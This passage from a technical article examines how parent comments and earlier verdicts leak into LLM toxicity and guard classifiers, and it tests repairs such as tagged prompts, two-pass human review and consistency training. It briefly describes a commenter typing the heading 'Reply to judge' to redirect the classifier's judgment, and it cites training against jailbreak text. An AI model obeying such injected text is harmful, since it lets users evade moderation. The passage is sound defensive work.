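where *w* is a comment's weight in the trend, *p* its predicted probability of being toxic, *Z* its human label (1 or 0) and *π* the chance that the audit would select it. Suppose the model gives a comment a 10% chance of being toxic, but the raters call it toxic. The prediction was off by 0.9. If the comment had one chance in 50 of being selected, the formula multiplies that error by 50, because the comment stands in for others that the audit didn't buy. The auditor knows every selection probability, so the errors in the predictions cancel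 out on average. A bad labeler makes the estimate less precise but can't bias it.

The cost depends on how small a trend the auditor wants to detect. For the depth trend in the news comments, which is −0.12 by the gold labels, the typical results are:

| Human labels | Margin of error | Range around −0.12 | Rules out Haiku's +0.93? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | ±1.34 | −1.46 to +1.22 | No |
| 1,000 | ±0.54 | −0.66 to +0.42 | Yes |
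| 8,000 | ±0.16 | −0.28 to +0.04 | Yes |

A thousand labels are enough to reject Haiku's trend, but even 8,000 are too few to distinguish the slight fall from no trend. Each label is a majority vote, usually of four raters in this collection. With three raters per label, 1,000 labels would take 3,000 judgments, and the margin would be about 16% wider than with all the available raters.

Measuring how strongly toxic parent comments attract toxic replies takes many more human labels, because the audit needs them for both comments in a pair. On the news comments, detecting a labeler's error in that ratio usually took 8,000 to 16,000 labels, and in 6 of 14 cases 16,000 were not enough.

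These figures come from simulated audits of collections that already had human labels for every comment, so Yue and Vance could check the answers. The 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Choosing comments uniformly at random, with the same predictions, gave wider intervals and would need roughly 1.8 times as many labels for the same precision.

As with any gold labels, the raters should see the same context as the labeler. Threadsafe measures the total error in a trend, so you still need the comparison with and without the parent comment to find out how much of that error comes from leakage.

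## Reducing leakage and checking the repair

Once a test has found leakage, the builder can change the prompt, the steps around the model or the model's training. Most builders will try a new prompt first because it takes almost no effort, but the published results for prompt changes are poor.

### Layout and instructions

A classifier needs to know where each text begins and which one to judge. Berriche, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *SPOT*, labelled every piece of context. They worked on French Facebook comments and looked for "stopping points", comments that question or interrupt a doubtful story. The input began with the comment itself, followed by whatever context was available:

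| Tag | Text | Longest allowed |
|---|---|---|
| – | The comment to judge | 600 tokens |
| PARENT | The comment it answers | 300 tokens |
| POST | The post's message | 200 tokens |
| ARTICLE | The shared article's title and description | 200 tokens each |
| ACCOUNT | The page or group | 50 tokens |
| DOMAIN | The article's website | 50 tokens |

The network could read only 512 tokens, so the program cut off the rest. Because the comment came first, long inputs normally lost context rather than any of the comment.

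F1 was 0.747 without context, 0.740 with only the parent, 0.770 with all the tagged context in one text, and 0.781 when the network encoded the context separately. Every version with context had tags, so the comparison can't show whether the tags helped. The best version still wrongly flagged 203 comments in the test set as stopping points, and 24 of those were replies to actual stopping points. That looks like assimilation, but confirming it would require testing the same replies under other parents.

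The team also put the tagged context into prompts for LLMs. When the prompt included worked examples, GPT-4o-mini's F1 was 0.629 without context and 0.556 with it. However, the prompt without context had ten examples and the other had four, so the context may not have caused the drop. Without examples, context raised F1 slightly, from 0.534 to 0.559.

In their prompt for news comments, Yue and Vance explained that the comment was a reply to an earlier one, which was included "for context", and added, "Rate the toxicity of the reply only." After the rating scale, they put the parent under the heading "Earlier comment (context)" and the reply under "Reply to rate", each between triple quotation marks. Their models still showed contrast, so the instruction was not enough to prevent it. The instruction may have reduced the contrast, but they ran no version without it for comparison.

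Their wording forbids rating the parent but doesn't explain what the parent is for. A builder could add that:

1. The forum's rules.
2. The heading "Earlier comment, for context only", then the parent in quotation marks.
3. The heading "Reply to judge", then the target in quotation marks.
4. The instruction "Use the earlier comment only to work out what the reply means. Flag the reply only if the reply itself breaks a rule."

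None of the studies above tested that last instruction, so it needs testing like any other change. The program should also strip these headings from users' text. Otherwise, a commenter could type "Reply to judge" followed by something harmless, and the classifier might judge that text instead of the actual comment.

She and her colleagues tried a similar instruction on guard models that saw retrieved documents. The new prompt warned that the user's message might contain retrieved passages and told the guard to ignore them. Three of the five guards that judged requests then changed fewer verdicts, as did all five that judged replies. But for four of the five that judged requests, a larger share of the remaining changes were from a correct verdict to a wrong one.

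The share of flips that introduce new errors (negative flips) can rise while their number falls. If a guard goes from ten flips, seven of them negative, to six flips, five of them negative, the share rises from 70% to 83%. Anyone testing such an instruction should therefore report both the number of negative flips and their share.

### Warnings, examples and longer reasoning

More reasoning helped only a little in the same study. At a high reasoning setting, GPT-oss-120B's flip rate fell by about 0.5 percentage points on requests and 1.5 on replies. The smaller GPT-oss-20B ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases. Newer models may reason more efficiently.

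Yue and Vance tried to correct Claude Haiku's habit of treating "you" as a sign of toxicity. With the main prompt, Haiku distorted the trend in toxicity by 1.24 points per level of depth. Most of the changes meant to improve the labels made this worse:

| Change to the prompt | Change in the distortion |
|---|---|
| A warning that addressing someone is not in itself toxic | +0.26 |
| Eight labelled examples | +0.29 |
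| Extended thinking before the answer | +0.83 |
| Instructions rewritten without "you" | +0.07, within the margin of error |

Haiku didn't see the parent comment in these runs, so they test a related bias rather than leakage, but they still show that a sensible instruction can backfire. The eight examples also raised Haiku's agreement with human labels (kappa) from 0.25 to 0.27, so a builder who chose the prompt by that measure would have chosen a worse one for this purpose.

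Asking for a rating from 0 to 100 worked better. When Haiku flagged as many comments as the raters had called toxic, starting with those it rated highest, the distortion fell from 1.19 to 0.39. But it caught only 37% of toxic comments, compared with 65% before. At a looser threshold, where it flagged 20% of comments, the distortion was still only 0.51, so the stricter threshold explains little of the improvement. The new prompt also changed the definition of toxicity, so either that or the new answer format could be responsible. Sonnet improved much less. When it flagged 30% of comments, its distortion was 1.22, compared with 1.40 with the original question.

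A larger model costs more and doesn't guarantee less leakage. In *AMEL*, the effect of earlier verdicts was half as large for GPT-5.2 as for GPT-4.1 Nano, but hardly differed between Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Among the replies in Yue and Vance's collection, showing the parent comment increased Haiku's distortion but barely changed Sonnet's (1.41 to 1.42), which was larger than Haiku's before either model saw the parent.

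### Changing what the model sees

The surest way to stop a text from influencing a verdict is to leave it out of the classifier's input. A guard that judges requests can run before the program adds any documents, which prevents every flip that She and colleagues found in request guards. If the documents might contain harmful instructions, a separate check can look for those. Changing the search method is a weaker fix. When the team replaced keyword search with one that matches passages by meaning, flip rates fell in all five request guards and four of the five reply guards, but many flips remained.

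Operators can also keep earlier comments and verdicts out of the prompt. *AMEL* recommends a fresh conversation for each item, which removes this kind of leakage completely. With the lengths in Anthropic's example, giving each post its own prompt takes about six times as much input text as putting 25 posts in one prompt. Operators can still submit the prompts in bulk. Yue and Vance sent up to 30,000 requests in one batch, each with its own prompt.

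*AMEL* suggests that operators who must judge several items in one conversation mix items likely to get a "yes" with items likely to get a "no". Its results give little support for this, since evenly split histories moved verdicts almost as far as mostly-"no" histories did.

Parent comments are harder to leave out because some replies make no sense without them. A site could use the predictor of context sensitivity from Xenos and colleagues to include the parent only when the reply seems to need it. They suggested using the predictor to tell human moderators when to read the parent, but it could also be used to choose a classifier's input. Its area under the precision–recall curve was 42%, compared with 13% for a baseline that gave every comment the same score. Many of the comments it selects will therefore not need their parents, but this matters little if the alternative is to include the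 parent every time.

The bigger problem is that the program can miss replies like "A brick is more effective." Selecting comments this way may also reduce leakage less than expected. If the program mostly selects short replies in arguments between two people, it will show Haiku the parent comment in exchanges where Haiku already wrongly flags many comments.

A site could also rewrite the text before classifying it. In Yue and Vance's 5% sample, changing "you" to "they" lowered Haiku's false-positive rate from 18.8% to 15.8% and its recall from 65.0% to 60.7%. Per 1,000 comments, that is about 28 fewer wrong flags and three more missed toxic comments. Rewriting may suit a researcher measuring trends, but a site that removes comments would be judging users by words they didn't write. It also does little to repair leakage, since most of Haiku's distortion remained when the parent was visible.

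*A required quotation* is another simple safeguard. The model has to copy the words in the target that break a rule, and an ordinary program checks that those words occur there. If the only insult is in the parent, the check fails and the site doesn't act on the flag. The safeguard doesn't help when the model quotes harmless words and calls them hostile, or when the target repeats the insult to object to it. It also doesn't address contrast, because it applies only to comments the model has flagged.

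*CST*, by Wang and colleagues, describes the most similar system that has been tested. It shows human reviewers selected messages in their original wording, grouped by subject and linked to their place in the thread. Reviewers took at least 27.3% less time than with a reference display, and at least 94.7% of their decisions were correct. These results support giving reviewers exact quotations, but the study didn't test requiring a quotation before flagging a message, because the evidence selected never changes a message's risk score.

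*CST* scores each message from its own text and uses the replies around it only to rank discussions and organise the evidence. This separation is useful because a heated thread can move up the queue without affecting any message's score. The drawback is context neglect, since "I agree." gets the same score in every thread.

### Two verdicts and a person

In a two-pass design, the classifier judges the target alone and then again with its context. The site acts when the verdicts agree and sends the comment to a person when they don't:

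| Alone | With context | What may have happened | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Keep | The reply is harmless, or both verdicts missed the abuse | Keep |
| Flag | Flag | The reply is abusive, or both verdicts are wrong | Flag |
| Keep | Flag | Assimilation, or context that reveals abuse | Send to a person |
| Flag | Keep | Contrast, or context that makes the reply harmless | Send to a person |

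The two passes need separate conversations, or the first verdict could influence the second. The reviewer should see the parent and the target but neither verdict, for the same reason.

When the two passes disagree, a person has to decide, because the disagreement doesn't show which verdict is right. An abusive parent comment may change the verdict on both "Please keep this about the article" and "A brick is more effective", but only the second change is correct. The design also can't catch errors that both passes make, such as those the word "you" triggers in Haiku.

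None of the studies above tested this design, but Yue and Vance's figures give a minimum workload. Showing Haiku the parent raised its flag rate by 8.5 points, so the two verdicts must differ on at least 8.5% of replies, which is more than the share of comments that raters called toxic. Some disagreements would be due to chance.

A site that can't handle so many reviews could remove a reply only when the classifier flags it both with and without the parent comment. This would prevent wrongful removals caused by the parent alone, but it would leave up replies that are abusive only in context, along with abusive replies that the classifier misses because the parent is worse.

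### Training on changed contexts

The repair that takes the most work is to train the classifier on the same reply under different parent comments. The correct label for a context-invariant reply stays the same, so the parent's tone no longer predicts it. The training data also needs context-dependent replies whose labels do change, or the classifier will learn to ignore context altogether.

The trainer can also penalise changes in the score directly. If *s*(*t*, *c*) is the score between 0 and 1 that the classifier gives to target *t* in context *c*, the quantity to minimise is

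error on the labels + λ × (*s*(*t*, *c*) − *s*(*t*, *c*′))²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A reply that scores 0.3 under a civil parent and 0.7 under an abusive one adds 0.16λ. The penalty should apply only to context-invariant replies. A second penalty can discourage reliance on context alone: the trainer replaces the target with "NA" and penalises any score that still depends on the parent.

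None of the moderation or guard studies above tested these methods against context leakage. The closest is *Guarding the Meaning*, which trained guard models to give the same score to several paraphrases of a chatbot's reply. After this training, verdicts changed much less often between paraphrases, and accuracy on a standard safety test rose slightly on average. The training varied the reply's wording but not the context around it.

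Researchers have trained chatbots to ignore misleading context. In one method, described in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), the model first answers a plain prompt. The researchers then add text that invites flattery or tries to get around the model's safety rules, and train the model to give its original answer to the longer prompt. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) applies a newer version of this method to 100 harmful requests and their disguised forms.

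In moderation, the plain prompt would contain only the reply, and the longer one would add the parent. Using this method on every comment would teach the model to ignore the parent, including in the two "I agree." threads. The method would also preserve any mistake the model makes when it sees the reply alone, so the trainer should use human labels or at least remove the wrong verdicts first.

Training can also replace one kind of error with another. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (2022) reports that hate-speech and sexism classifiers trained on minimally edited examples had higher false-positive rates than classifiers trained without them. Anuchitanukul and colleagues added invented contexts to their training data and welcomed the classifier's increased sensitivity to toxicity in the context, although this makes assimilation more likely.

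### An acceptance checklist

1. Before testing, set a limit for each kind of error according to the harm it does.
2. Rerun the paired test on the complete system, including any human review, using replies that played no part in designing the repair.
3. Report wrong flags and missed abuse separately, under civil and abusive parents. Don't rely on accuracy or F1.
4. Report *uptake*, the share of context-dependent replies that the system judges correctly under both parents.
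5. Try more than one kind of irrelevant context. Zhang and colleagues found that different kinds only partly affected the same questions.
6. Approve the repair only if the whole margin of error is within the limit. A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that leakage is small.
7. Repeat the test whenever the model, prompt or threshold changes, and at regular intervals in between. *AMEL* warns that a provider may update a model without changing the name that developers use to call it.

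### Applying it to one classifier

The invented classifier from the paired test runs on a site where 17% of the replies to abusive comments are themselves abusive, so 1,000 such replies include 830 that are not abusive and 170 that are. Raising the rate of wrong flags by one percentage point causes 8.3 more wrongful removals, while raising the rate of missed abuse by one point causes 1.7 more misses. The operator considers a wrongful removal twice as bad as a miss, so the first increase does almost ten times as much harm as the second.

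The operator therefore allows an abusive parent to raise wrong flags by at most three points and missed abuse by at most eight. Uptake must be at least 50%, and reviewers can handle 150 of every 1,000 replies to abusive comments. The first figure in each pair is for civil parents and the second for abusive ones:

| Version | Harmless replies flagged | Abusive replies caught | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
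| Current | 5%, 14% | 82%, 71% | 60% |
| New instructions | 4%, 8% | 74%, 60% | 57% |
| Parent hidden | 6%, 6% | 78%, 78% | 0% |
| Two passes and a person | 3.9%, 5.2% | 84.8%, 81.3% | 54% |

The new instructions reduce wrong flags, but an abusive parent comment still raises their rate by four points and now makes the classifier miss more abuse than before. Hiding the parent comment from the classifier removes the leakage, but also all of the uptake.

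The last row assumes that reviewers decide 90% of cases correctly. Under abusive parents, both passes flag 16 of the 400 harmless replies and disagree on 48. Reviewers wrongly remove about five of those 48, so the system wrongly removes about 21 in total, or 5.2%. Both passes miss 68 of the 400 abusive replies and disagree on another 68. Reviewers miss about seven of those, so the system catches 81.3% of abusive replies. Uptake falls slightly because every context-dependent reply that the classifier used to judge correctly now needs a reviewer under one of its two parents, and reviewers get a tenth of these wrong.

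For every 1,000 replies to abusive comments, the two-pass version reduces wrongful removals from 116 to 43 and missed abuse from 49 to 32. It sends about 129 of those replies to reviewers, who can handle that many.

It isn't ready for approval, though. An abusive parent raises wrong flags by 1.3 points, but that figure has a margin of error of

1.96 × √((*d* − δ²) / *n*)

with the same symbols as in the sample-size formula for the paired test. If 5% of verdicts on harmless replies change (*d* = 0.05), the margin with 400 replies is 2.2 points. The true increase could then be as high as 3.5 points, which is over the limit of three. If the rates stay the same, testing 700 harmless replies would narrow the margin to about 1.7 points and bring the upper end just under the limit. For abusive replies, 400 are enough: if 10% of verdicts change, the increase in missed abuse is 3.5 points with a margin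 of 3.1, so even the upper end is below eight.
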